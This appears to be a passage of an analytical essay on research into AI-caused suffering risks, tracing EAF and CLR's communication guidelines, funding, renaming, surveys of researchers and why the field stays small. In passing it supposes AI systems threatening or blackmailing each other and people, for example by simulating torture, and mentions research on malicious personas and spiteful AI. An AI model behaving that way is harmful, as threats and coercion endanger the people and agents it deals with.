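Knutsson expected EAF and its partners to justify all this by citing a fear that pessimistic writing might inspire someone to kill, but he doubted that this was the whole explanation. Several people who endorsed Beckstead's document had promoted utilitarian ideas, and critics have long objected that utilitarianism can also require killing. He argued that if violence were their main concern, they should have been equally worried about their own writings. He suspected that they were more concerned about killing that would prevent a vast and happy future.

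In late October and early November, Knutsson sent questions to both organisations. Knutsson (2019) reproduces those he sent to Open Philanthropy. He asked whether the grant was explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines, whether anyone had told EAF that writing them would make a grant more likely or larger, and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. He also asked about similar arrangements with other grantees. According to his summary, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add beyond its page about the grant.

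In another published record, Knutsson (2019) summarises his exchange with Torges. He asked who chose the recommended texts and whether the July version of the guidelines used stronger language than the September one. Torges replied that he could not share further information. A few days later, he said that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson contrasts these refusals with the organisations' public commitments to openness.

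He writes that he does not have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay, does not mean to accuse anyone at EAF or FRI of bad intentions, and did not ask the people concerned for comment before publishing. Some readers found his points weak or his conduct bad, while others called the behaviour he described corrupt or totally unacceptable.

EAF later confirmed some of what he had asked about. In December 2019 it wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the two sets of guidelines. It also expected its own guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. EAF therefore saw a connection between the guidelines and the grant, but this does not establish that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition. Open Philanthropy also had less need for a secret condition, because it stated publicly that it wanted more emphasis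 on shared objectives.

The charge of suppression is harder to judge. The requests to leave out pessimistic conclusions and reconsider publication could have kept some arguments out of print, particularly if they were binding on people who depended on EAF for their income. But EAF only asked outsiders to comply, and neither Torges nor Vollmer stopped anything in the two cases whose outcome Knutsson knew. In his argument about motives, Knutsson also overlooks part of Beckstead's document. Beckstead condemned violence in the name of reducing existential risk as firmly as violence in the name of reducing suffering, so he did not treat pessimists as the only source of danger.

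### Whether the exchange was fair

A commenter on an online forum who learned of Beckstead's guidelines in December 2019 had a narrower objection. The commenter first welcomed them as a big deal for suffering-focused views, but on reflection thought the exchange was lopsided. People who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to care about astronomical suffering, so mentioning it is hardly a concession for them. Suffering-focused writers, however, had to cite arguments against their own moral views and soften their arguments against other people's. The commenter asked whether Beckstead's document similarly mentioned negative utilitarianism or the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

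It did not mention either by name. Beckstead did ask writers to point out when their claims depend on placing high value on the existence of future generations, an assumption that people who accept the procreation asymmetry reject. But writers can do this in a clause, and unlike EAF, he did not ask them to include the best arguments against the assumption.

The commenter thought the exchange could be a considerable success for suffering-focused people who mainly wanted to prevent s-risks, since more people would hear about the practical problem, and less emphasis on the founders' ethics might attract staff and donors. But it could be a loss for those who thought it important to spread suffering-focused views. The commenter suggested that two organisations might serve these aims better than one, with EAF emphasising moral uncertainty and another group making the case for suffering-focused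 ethics. People had already discussed a second organisation, and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which began work in 2020, argues openly for suffering-focused views.

EAF replied that the two documents were fairly similar, because under both, writers were asked to mention moral uncertainty and arguments important to the other side while representing their own views honestly. It also thought balanced arguments would be more likely to win effective altruists over to suffering-focused ethics. Its recent workshops and requests for comments on early drafts had received a lot of engagement, unlike its earlier writing on the subject. EAF was less sure that balanced arguments would work better outside effective altruism. The commenter still saw a difference in how each side treated the other's concerns, but accepted that the arrangement might be fair anyway.

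The commenter then asked whether people could still argue, honestly and politely, against prioritising extinction risks, or even for voluntary human extinction. EAF replied briefly that the first seemed fine, but that the second might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context.

In a later discussion, the same commenter argued that the guidelines biased the public debate, and that researchers who hear less about how the future could be bad may underestimate the chance that efforts to secure humanity's survival will do harm. But the commenter was unsure whether the guidelines were bad overall. Another participant thought that Knutsson's essay contained some reasonable evidence of bias at influential organisations, but overstated how strong that evidence was and made some over-the-top claims. This participant thought it likely that some staff there were biased against suffering-focused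 views, but only plausible that this bias was much stronger than the opposite one.

EAF admitted in December 2019 that it had not sought feedback on the guidelines systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. It released both documents that month, about two months after Knutsson's essay. EAF maintained that most of the people it had asked were in favour.

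### The postponed review

EAF told its critics that it would reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, then adjust them or, in the worst case, drop them. It had already softened at least one request. In September 2019 it asked writers to focus on practical measures against s-risks and not on how the future might turn out badly, but a published version that the commenter later quoted only asked them to "consider discussing" such measures. EAF kept its general recommendation to write about practical measures without mentioning how the future could be bad overall.

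By the end of 2020, EAF's work on s-risks had moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which reported that it had postponed the evaluation by a few months. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* explains that the evaluation had slipped into 2021 and had received fewer resources than planned. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 and promised a more thorough evaluation that year.

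By the time CLR reported the extension, the two years of the grant had passed and CLR relied mainly on another funder. A critic could still point out that it consulted Open Philanthropy, its former funder, before deciding what its researchers should say in public. CLR may have hoped for more money from Open Philanthropy, or may simply have thought the arrangement worked.

EAF and its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, saw some benefits. In 2019 EAF was able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, two of the most widely read sources on the subject among effective altruists. The Center reported that in 2020 its staff gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, FHI and three other research centres. EAF remembered little collaboration before 2018, so this was a clear change. The guidelines were only one possible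 cause, because EAF also moved to London and published a technical research agenda at about the same time.

The promised review may never have taken place. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* does not mention the guidelines, and it is unclear whether CLR renewed, replaced or abandoned them after that year. CLR remained cautious, though, and wrote that it left much of its research unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, and that its care in communicating about them limited how it could do outreach. It expected the s-risk community to keep growing slowly unless it found a way to reach more people in effective altruism.

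## Whether moral views or probability estimates explain the neglect

In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Dawn Drescher asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum why so few people worked on s-risks from AI. She posted the question not long after the Center on Long-Term Risk predicted slow growth for its community. She had tried researching the subject herself before turning to ways of funding altruistic projects. She guessed that about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks as on alignment, although she considered s-risks more important and more tractable. She posted several possible explanations as separate answers, argued against some of them, and asked readers to vote for those they thought applied or add their own.

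### Drescher's question and the answers

Several people had told Drescher that s-risks are too unlikely to work on, or that they are a tenth as likely as extinction and therefore a lower priority. She replied that a tenfold difference in probability doesn't make s-risks a lower priority if they would be far more than ten times as bad. She had also heard that people find it hard to devote themselves to preventing something that probably won't happen, and she had no answer to this. That difficulty could keep people from working on s-risks even if they shared her values and probability estimates.

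Drescher's own estimate started from a 90 per cent chance that several powerful AI systems would emerge at about the same time. She thought s-risks were 1 to 10 per cent as likely as that, since one coordination failure could start a war between AIs. Multiplying the two gives 0.9 to 9 per cent, and she settled on a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent. One reader objected that a war between misaligned AIs need not involve suffering, because nobody can blackmail a paperclip maximiser by threatening to simulate torture. Drescher agreed that she was mainly thinking of AIs that are almost but not completely aligned.

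Readers who gave low probability estimates did not always consider s-risks a low priority. One reader saw no realistic scenario in which an AI would want to produce suffering, and thought suffering subroutines were unlikely. But the same reader expected human sadists to torture digital copies of people for fun, and ranked s-risks second among causes worth working on.

Another suggested explanation was that the subject is too sad. Extreme suffering is draining to think about, and the technology founders who pay for much of the research may prefer exciting projects to prudent precautions. Drescher replied that the work is mostly writing papers and game theory simulations, which makes it easy to keep the suffering out of mind. This may not help people who are put off before they start. One reader wrote that pain-related trauma made it frightening to think about s-risks for long, and guessed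 that a few alignment researchers stay away for similar reasons. Extinction is a grim subject too, so sadness can explain why s-risks are more neglected only if people find suffering much harder to think about than death.

Some people may assume that only negative utilitarians have a reason to care about s-risks. Drescher answered with a version of the shared-values argument, supposing that about as many people object to involuntary suffering as to death. If this misunderstanding is common, it should be one of the easier obstacles to remove, because people can correct it without changing their values or forecasts.

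The fear of encouraging extremists, which was behind EAF's communication guidelines, would mainly affect what people say, since someone who worries that talk of s-risks could inspire violence can still work on them privately. Drescher thought the fear was greatly exaggerated, and compared it to avoiding the subject of gun violence in case this helps people who want to overthrow the US constitution. Silence could still keep the field small, since people are unlikely to join a field they have never heard of. Drescher thought it quite likely that many people didn't know enough about s-risks. A 16-year-old who had tried to read the main authors found their essays too hard and theoretical, and still could not imagine how an AI might suffer.

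Other obstacles are practical. One reader gave the example of a nurse convinced by a book about AI. The nurse would need a second degree and enough money to live on while studying, and even people with a computer science degree have only a slim chance of a job at an alignment organisation. Drescher had found that research gave her feedback too slowly to hold her attention. These difficulties affect alignment too, so they help explain why both fields are small, but not why alignment is about ten times the size of s-risk research, unless openings in s-risk research are even harder to find.

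Drescher also mentioned self-interest. Extinction would kill people alive today, while the victims of the worst s-risks would probably be digital minds or people not yet born. Someone who cares mainly about the present generation would therefore prioritize preventing extinction, however they weigh suffering against happiness.

Ratios, a LessWrong user, asked a similar question there and also received both moral and factual answers. One commenter argued from probability that an AI that would take humans apart to use their atoms would probably do the same to any other suffering minds. Commenters also said that people weigh suffering very differently, that they disagree about what an s-risk is, and that many care less about other people's suffering than about their good experiences.

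Votes on Drescher's answers are a poor guide to which reason matters most. She asked why other people neglected s-risks, so voters were guessing about their colleagues' reasons. Some of her answers gave both a reason and her rebuttal, so an upvote could endorse either. One forum member complained that readers had become more likely to downvote anything they disagreed with, although the forum has a separate button for disagreement. The researchers least interested in s-risks were also the least likely to open a post about "AI hell". High votes could show that people who already follow the subject find a reason plausible, but not how many researchers have stayed away because of it.

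### Surveys of values and priorities

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists about their values and opinions. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 125 responses from alignment researchers and 250 from effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. Nearly all respondents came through posts on the two forums Drescher had used, and AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. The alignment researchers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 per cent of them led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

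AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers and scored them on three moral values: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Both groups scored low on traditionalism. Effective altruists scored significantly higher on compassion, while alignment researchers leaned more towards liberty. AE Studio suggests that effective altruists may therefore be more receptive to work with plainly humanitarian results.

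This loosely fits the idea that s-risk work appeals less to alignment researchers because of their values. But a compassionate person might most want to save lives or make people happier. The score does not measure how much happiness someone would give up to prevent extreme suffering, which is where suffering-focused people differ from others.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop also published the alignment results separately, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024). In a later comment, Berg reported a closer link between moral values and opinions about AI. The surveyed researchers broadly supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The team trained a statistical model to predict each researcher's answer from their personality, values and moral scores, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor. Berg took this to mean that attitudes to liberty generally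 influence whether researchers support a pause.

However, a good predictor is not necessarily a cause, and the result depends on which predictors the team included. Berg does not list the researchers' own estimates of how dangerous AI is among them. If those estimates predict support for a pause even better, this analysis could not have shown it.

The survey also suggests that preferences for certain kinds of research may explain some of the neglect, whatever researchers think about ethics or the probability of s-risks. Alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and tend to do, and about interpretability, which studies how the systems work internally. They were less enthusiastic about theoretical work. AE Studio suspects that the popular areas offer quicker, more measurable and more prestigious progress, though it prefers neglected approaches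 and so has some interest in saying this. The research on bargaining and decision theory that Gloor came to favour is largely theoretical, so a researcher who likes quick experimental results might not pursue it even if they thought s-risks were likely and terrible.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers both misjudged their colleagues' views on important questions. Effective altruists rated the promise of work on AI risk at 3.84 out of 5 on average, but expected the average to be 4.43. Only about a quarter agreed that long-term causes should be the movement's main focus, though respondents expected more than 40 per cent to agree. Alignment researchers wrongly believed that their field generally expected AGI within five years. Both groups could also overestimate how much their colleagues would disapprove of s-risk work, which might keep researchers away from it even if few of them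 distrusted it themselves.

Polls about priorities are also hard to interpret because people can cast the same vote for different reasons. In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. One participant expected Knutsson to vote against prioritizing extinction prevention, because Knutsson had argued that measures against extinction should be taken only if they do not increase s-risks or disasters in individual lives. But someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or who hopes to turn a good future into a magnificent one, could cast the same vote. The total would not show how many voters cared about s-risks, or why.

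*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the bolder claim that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. It adds that most of the utilitarians at the leading developers favour total utilitarianism, the traditional kind.

The commentary supports this claim by citing personal and professional ties between senior staff at AI companies and the effective altruism movement. It also cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. But someone can work with effective altruists, or marry one, without being a utilitarian, and AE Studio's results show that effective altruists are divided about the long-term future. A survey of the moral views of staff at these companies could test the claim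 more directly.

Even if the claim is true, it does not explain much by itself. Total utilitarians usually put alignment first, but they also think a program's suffering would matter as much as equally intense human suffering, so they have more reason than most people to worry about suffering subroutines. Whether they work on s-risks will depend on how likely they think such suffering is.

AI Frontiers published the claim in a warning that these utilitarians might risk human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of blissful AIs. Traditional utilitarians now face some of the suspicion that suffering-focused people have long faced.

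### How values and estimates affect each other

People who decline to work on s-risks often both think the danger is low and hold a moral view that gives suffering no special priority. One reader of Drescher's question thought s-risks unlikely, and might refuse an even gamble between a terrible dystopia and a wonderful utopia, but would perhaps accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the dystopia and a 90 per cent chance of the utopia. If extinction counts as zero, anyone who accepts the second gamble over extinction must think the dystopia is at most nine times as bad as the utopia is good, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Losing the utopia to the dystopia is then at most ten times as bad as losing it to extinction.

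Christiano's estimates put the threshold at 1,000, and someone with these values gives the worst outcome about a hundredth of that weight. They would change their mind if they came to think the outcome was a hundred times as bad as they do now, or that s-risk work was a hundred times as likely to succeed. Their choice depends on the product of the two judgments, so it makes little sense to ask which one explains it.

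Among the few people who have given numbers online, moral weights vary far more than probability estimates. Drescher would accept a second of extreme suffering in return for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 300 million to one. Another reader thought of s-risks as perhaps twice as bad as human extinction, and on most days would rather endure an hour of the worst pain than lose three hours of life. By contrast, Christiano's guess at the probability of s-risks is only a factor of ten below the figure Drescher had heard.

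This is modest evidence that who takes up the work depends more on values than on forecasts. Drescher's ratio compares experiences, not whole futures, and she says it varies greatly between imagined cases. People who think s-risks are negligible also tend not to give a probability. If they did, the estimates might vary as widely as the moral weights.

Values can also influence probability estimates. One reader told Drescher that they could not think of any realistic scenarios, but probably could if they gave it more thought. People think more about outcomes they already care about, so those with suffering-focused values will know more ways for an s-risk to happen. They may also count more outcomes as relevant, such as the by-product suffering that Christiano set aside in the discussion of Daniel's talk.

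Forecasts influence values in turn. The reader who considered the two gambles had a view of future minds similar to Shulman's, which made a small risk of dystopia seem more worth taking. Someone who thinks s-risks are practically impossible has even less reason to decide how bad they would be, and may never find out whether their values are suffering-focused.

### An experiment that could separate them

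An experiment would not have to rely on the reasons people give. A large group of alignment researchers could each read the same short proposal for preventing AI agents from making threats or giving in to them, with only two details varied, each at random. The proposal would come either from an organisation known for suffering-focused ethics or from a general alignment group, and its stated purpose would be to prevent either vast suffering or costly conflicts between AIs. To avoid deceiving anyone about who wrote it, people from both organisations could write the proposal together, with each version naming only one organisation.

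The readers would rate the proposal's technical quality, its chance of success and the likelihood of the problem. They would then divide real money between the proposal and ordinary alignment work, because it is easy to approve of a proposal when no money is at stake. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in their values and forecasts, so any large difference in their answers should come from the two details. The possible explanations predict different results.

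| Explanation | If the organisation is suffering-focused | If the purpose is to prevent suffering | Who gives most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrust of the people | Readers give less | Readers give less if they guess the authors' ethics | Those who trust suffering-focused colleagues |
| Different moral priorities | No change | Readers give less but rate the quality the same | Those who give suffering the most weight |
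| Doubts about the merits | No change | No change | Those who think the danger likely and the method sound |

Mistrust could also lower the ratings of technical quality, because people often find an argument weaker when they dislike its source. In a survey that only asked researchers for their opinion of the proposal, this effect would look like doubt about the proposal's merits. The experiment could detect the effect because the argument would be identical in every version.

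But lower ratings for the suffering-focused organisation would not prove prejudice, because a reader might reasonably take the name as a sign of less skill, given the gap in technical knowledge that Gloor acknowledged. Adding a third organisation, with an equally limited technical record but no connection to suffering-focused ethics, would help to separate prejudice from doubts about skill. The experimenters could also give some readers a short argument that conflicts between AIs are likely, and others an argument that they are unlikely. If the amounts given hardly differed between these groups, forecasts would probably not be the main obstacle.

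Recruiting enough people would be difficult. If 125 researchers took part, as in AE Studio's survey, about 62 would see each organisation's name. If their ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point effect by the usual statistical standards. It would have the same chance of detecting that the name matters more when the stated purpose is to prevent suffering only if the name's effect were about a full point larger in that case. A weaker bias could easily go unnoticed, even if it was strong enough to change the outcome of a close funding decision.

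The experiment would also measure only how researchers react today. Suppose a researcher stopped reading about s-risks in 2017 because the founders' ethics put them off, and never learned how such outcomes might come about. They might now give all four versions the same low score, which would look like a judgement on the merits.

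## Names, funders and staff since 2016

Between 2016 and 2020 the word "suffering" largely dropped out of the names for this research. Gloor wrote about "suffering-focused AI safety" in 2016, and Baumann chose "worst-case AI safety" in 2018. From 2019 researchers at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) mostly described their subject as conflict and cooperation between AI systems. In 2020 EAF renamed its s-risk work the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a name that doesn't specify which risks the group studies.

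### The case that only the labels changed

A sceptic can argue that the aim, the people and the ideas stayed the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* says that the organisation addresses worst-case risks from advanced AI "in order to reduce s-risks". The neutral phrase about worst-case risks comes first, but the purpose is the one Gloor had in 2016.

All five 2024 trustees of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) were already involved with EAF in 2019. Vollmer and Torges were its directors, and Baumann, Daniel and Chi Nguyen commented on its plans for 2020. Some of CLR's ideas are also old. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) lists ways of implementing surrogate goals among the year's research topics, six years after Baumann wrote up the idea.

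The sceptic could add that the neutral vocabulary lets outsiders approve of the work without learning why its backers want it. The Charity Commission's register entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in England and Wales describes research into the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, and does not mention suffering. In the annual report attached to the entry, however, CLR says it wants to reduce "the worst risks of astronomical suffering". CLR registered the advancement of education as its main charitable purpose, so charity law may explain the bland summary better than a wish to hide anything.

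### What happened to the names

Gloor's 2016 report had both "suffering-focused" and "fail-safe" in its title, three years before Open Philanthropy asked EAF to emphasise shared objectives. He defined "fail-safe" in a footnote on the first page, and in the introduction he called the approach "something that people with many different value systems could get behind". These dates do not fit the idea that the founders adopted fail-safe language later to make an unpopular programme respectable. Gloor may have chosen the wording to win allies, but he did not use it to replace something blunter.

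The report exists in two versions. The original subtitle is "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", and the copy that CLR now publishes has "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". Both have the same abstract, report number and date (June 2016). The revision removed the claim that these measures might be the top intervention but kept "suffering-focused" in the main title. Someone trying to hide the ethics would have done the opposite. The change fits better with Gloor's later doubts about his proposals.

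A link inside the report also changed. In the original, it leads to an essay filed under "thoughts on robots, AI and intelligence explosion", while in CLR's copy it leads to one filed under "artificial intelligence and its implications for future suffering". In this small case, the newer label is more explicit.

EAF explained its 2020 change of name in advance, and none of its reasons concerned ethics. It thought "Foundational Research Institute" sounded too grandiose and confusing for the kind of research it did, and had received unsolicited feedback saying so. "Effective Altruism Foundation" did not describe its activities well and was easily confused with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially once both were in Britain. EAF was also working hard at the time on how outsiders saw it, so it may have had other reasons that it did not publish. But neither of the old names mentioned suffering,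 so dropping them did not hide a concern with it.

The subject of the research also changed. Gloor's programme of 2016 included backup goals, dummy goals for early tests and safety work on the most dangerous kinds of AI. The research agenda that EAF planned to follow in 2020 included these topics instead:

- how AI systems could make commitments that others believe
- how they could bargain without a destructive fight, for example by using surrogate goals
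- how human overseers behave when AI systems deal with each other or with people
- what experiments with existing AI systems can teach about failures to cooperate.

Only surrogate goals, which date from 2018, have a clear precursor in the earlier writings on worst-case safety. The agenda also stated its motive openly, describing threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, as possibly "among the largest sources of expected suffering". By 2025 CLR had added experiments on the malicious "personas" that language models can take on. "Conflict and cooperation" was therefore a fair description of new work, and more informative about what the researchers did than "suffering-focused AI safety" would have been.

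The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) changed its appeals for money more than its aim. In late 2019 EAF recommended itself to donors who found its strategy sound and who also leaned towards suffering-focused ethics, thought s-risks fairly likely compared with very good futures, or considered the work especially neglected. It advised everyone else to give elsewhere. Three years later, CLR offered reasons to donate that did not depend on s-risks. A donor might value its work on conflict between AI systems because such conflict could cause other kinds of disaster, or might want more research on decision theory or on when advanced AI will arrive. The new appeal would have been misleading only if CLR had not done the research it advertised.

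### What would count as wider support

Praise is weak evidence of support because it takes little effort to give. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a testimonial for CLR's appeal at the end of 2022. He wrote, "I'm glad that someone on earth is doing CLR's job", and said that CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognise. He added that he would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he considered "obvious dead-ends".

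Soares found the aim acceptable, and his reservation was about the methods rather than the founders' ethics. He did not commit MIRI to any of the work. CLR picked the testimonials for a fundraiser, so they are not evidence of what alignment researchers in general thought.

Wider support would mean that funders without a special concern for suffering paid for the work, and that people who do not share the founders' ethics chose to do it. This support would also have to last, since a single grant might only show that a funder was curious or wanted better relations with a neighbouring group. Work that depended on one friendly donor could shrink quickly when that donor had less to give.

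### CLR's income and spending

EAF's 2020 budget was $994,000, for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) became much larger, although its income has fallen every year since 2022. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from CLR's accounts, and those for 2025 come from its *2025 Budget*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | not given |
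| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | 17 |
| 2025 (planned) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million | not given |

The rise in CLR's spending in 2024 is a poor guide to how much research it did, because CLR was leaving its office. It paid £602,000 for rent and maintenance, set aside £115,000 for repairs to the old premises, and recorded £282,000 in depreciation, mostly from writing off improvements it could not take with it. Together these came to about £1 million, or 42 per cent of all spending.

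The apparent cut in 2025 is misleading for the same reason. The budget leaves out depreciation and the CLR Fund, from which CLR makes grants to other researchers. Without those two items, CLR spent £1.94 million in 2024 and planned to spend £1.50 million in 2025. The saving on premises was larger than that difference, so CLR planned to spend about 10 per cent more on everything else.

Although its income had been falling, CLR expected to receive £478,000 more than it spent in 2025. It then asked donors for another $400,000 for 2026, to hire more researchers and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep a year's spending in reserve.

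CLR's finances had been much weaker at the end of 2022. Citing unspecified "recent events", it said it had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and that staff had accepted voluntary pay cuts. Even with these cuts, it had only enough money for six months. It hoped to get a grant from a large institution in the first half of 2023.

### Who gave the money

"Related parties" gave CLR £1.63 million in 2023, more than half of its £3.04 million income. This accounting term covers people and organisations with close ties to a charity, such as its trustees or bodies they control. In 2024 related parties gave £472,000, about a fifth of the total.

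This could mean that CLR had found new supporters, but there are less encouraging explanations. Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired the board at the end of 2022, was no longer a trustee in 2024. If a donor counted as a related party only through a former trustee, the figure would later exclude its donations, even if it gave as much as before. In 2024 EAF also began to close down and passed donations on to CLR, and some of that money probably came from people who had supported EAF for years. CLR does not name its related parties in the accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had found new supporters.

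One friendly funder is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that gives CLR money and that CLR has advised on grants to others. CLR describes the relationship as an affiliation. Since 2019 the funder has been called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Polaris Ventures (from 2022) and Macroscopic Ventures, and none of these names refers to suffering. It had about $550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets that were hard to sell, and about $200 million ten months later. A field that relied on such a donor could lose funding for reasons unrelated to its ideas or reputation.

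Continued funding from Open Philanthropy would be better evidence of wider support, because it had been ambivalent about EAF's work when it made the 2019 grant. The Center on Long-Term Risk still lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among its institutional donors, in a list updated in October 2026. But the list has no dates or amounts, so the entry may refer to later grants or only to the $1 million of 2019.

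The same list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds a wide range of projects concerned with humanity's future. According to the Longterm Wiki's online database entry *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, gave CLR $200,000 through the fund in 2025. This is the best example with a known date of recent money from outside the founders' circle. The grant was less than a tenth of CLR's budgeted income for that year.

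The largest known commitment to a neighbouring field was a $15 million pledge to the Cooperative AI Foundation from CLR's ally, the non-profit now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation began with this pledge in 2021 and supports research to help AI systems cooperate with people and with each other. Well-known people from the leading laboratories have given it their names and time. It initially listed Donnelly as a prospective trustee alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the researchers Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield. Its later board includes Horvitz, two Google DeepMind researchers and Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025 and now makes grants for Macroscopic. The foundation has also helped to fund CLR's research on what makes AI systems spiteful.

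### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes books and essays, has always had a name that makes its ethics clear. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025), an appeal for donations, lists suffering-focused ethics and the avoidance of worst-case outcomes as the center's main subjects. It also reports that the center has expanded its team and wants to raise $200,000 for the following year. All of the center's money comes from individual donors, whereas about 91 per cent of CLR's income in 2024 came from grants.

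Institutions may prefer to fund the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) over the Center for Reducing Suffering because CLR talks about worst-case risks and doesn't put suffering in its name. But the two groups differ in too many other ways for their funding to show this. CLR is older, does technical research with AI systems and has an affiliated funder. Institutions could favour it because they want experiments rather than essays. The Center for Reducing Suffering may also have applied for fewer grants.

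### Beside AI safety as a whole

CLR's planned spending for 2025 and the amount the Center for Reducing Suffering hoped to raise for 2026 total roughly $2.2 million. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million, around 18 times as much, on a single call for proposals in technical AI safety. Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). AI companies also fund their own safety teams, and counting that money would widen the gap further.

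Drescher guessed that about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks as on alignment. The funding gap looks larger, but its size depends on what counts as s-risk work. Including everything the Cooperative AI Foundation pays for would make the s-risk total much higher, while counting CLR's experiments on personas as ordinary alignment research would lower it. As s-risk specialists' work becomes more like other researchers' work, the two budgets become harder to separate, and a small s-risk budget becomes weaker evidence that nobody is doing the work.

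### Who does the work

CLR does not publish its employees' moral views, so outsiders cannot directly check how many share the founders' ethics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left CLR in 2022 to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in a testimonial that work on cooperation between AIs and on s-risks was a high priority "almost regardless of your values". He said he had moved because he was mostly forecasting AI progress, which was easier inside an AI laboratory.

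Others who took part in CLR's summer research programme went on to mainstream alignment groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. These groups were evidently willing to hire people with s-risk research on their CVs, which counts against the idea that working in the field made someone unemployable. But these people then worked on their new employers' priorities, so the programme could be well regarded while the s-risk field stayed small.

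CLR's average headcount rose from 13 to 17 between 2023 and 2024, but its salary bill fell from £831,000 to £751,000. The number of employees earning at least £60,000 also fell, from nine to five. The added staff were probably junior or on short contracts. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, who had become research director, left in August. CLR had to neglect its work on building a community of researchers during this period.

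Recruitment was difficult even when there was money to spend. At the end of 2019 EAF had $600,000 in its grant fund it had not managed to give away, partly because it could not hire someone to help choose the recipients. In 2022 CLR was in individual contact with over 150 people who might contribute to its work, and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable. It described its community's growth as modest.

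In 2025 the summer programme attracted a record number of applications. CLR accepted four people, down from ten the year before, and said it wanted to maintain high standards and give each of them enough attention. The applications suggest that interest was growing, perhaps because the experiments on personas had drawn attention from other safety researchers. But the number of applications doesn't show whether people applied out of concern about s-risks, to learn how to run experiments on language models, or because jobs in AI safety are scarce.

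The board has changed less than the staff. Every trustee in 2024 came from EAF's circle in 2019, so nobody who joined through the newer research had yet become a member of the board, which has final responsibility for the charity. Trustees often serve for a long time, and CLR may have valued their experience, but the board's composition supports the sceptic's argument better than the research programme does.

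### Suffering in the title again

In 2026, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposed a field that would study how laws, institutions and norms for AI can reduce suffering as effectively as possible. It would cover public health, animal welfare, war, the concentration of power and the possible suffering of AI systems. Researchers would rank problems by how important they are, how easy they are to solve and how little attention they receive.

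The Center expects the new field to appeal most to people who already put suffering first. It tells everyone else that suffering is deeply important under virtually every plausible moral theory, and that policymakers may neglect it in practice because so few people study it. Gloor and Daniel made the same shared-values argument, but the Center makes it under an openly suffering-focused title, so writers can evidently use it without the neutral label.

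The two vocabularies can coexist, and Baumann has been involved in both organisations. By 2026 the organisations had divided the work roughly as a forum commenter suggested in 2019, with one focusing on s-risks and the other arguing openly for suffering-focused ethics.

Many of the measures the Center mentions, including testing and monitoring AI systems, restrictions on their use and agreements between countries, are familiar from other proposals for governing AI. Its distinctive suggestion is to check whether rules governments want for other reasons, such as national security, would also reduce suffering, and to amend them if not. For example, a limit on dangerous AI research might do nothing for animals, and a treaty between great powers might not cover digital minds. A policymaker could accept such an amendment without caring much about the field's name.

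Another paper from 2026 calls large-scale suffering caused by AI a "moral blind spot" in governance. It distinguishes three sources of such suffering: human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows society's present values. It emphasizes the third most. Many societies accept factory farming, for instance, and a powerful AI that learned its values from them might preserve or spread the practice. The paper recommends that developers assess how their systems affect suffering, and that governments cooperate on the basis of compassionate values.

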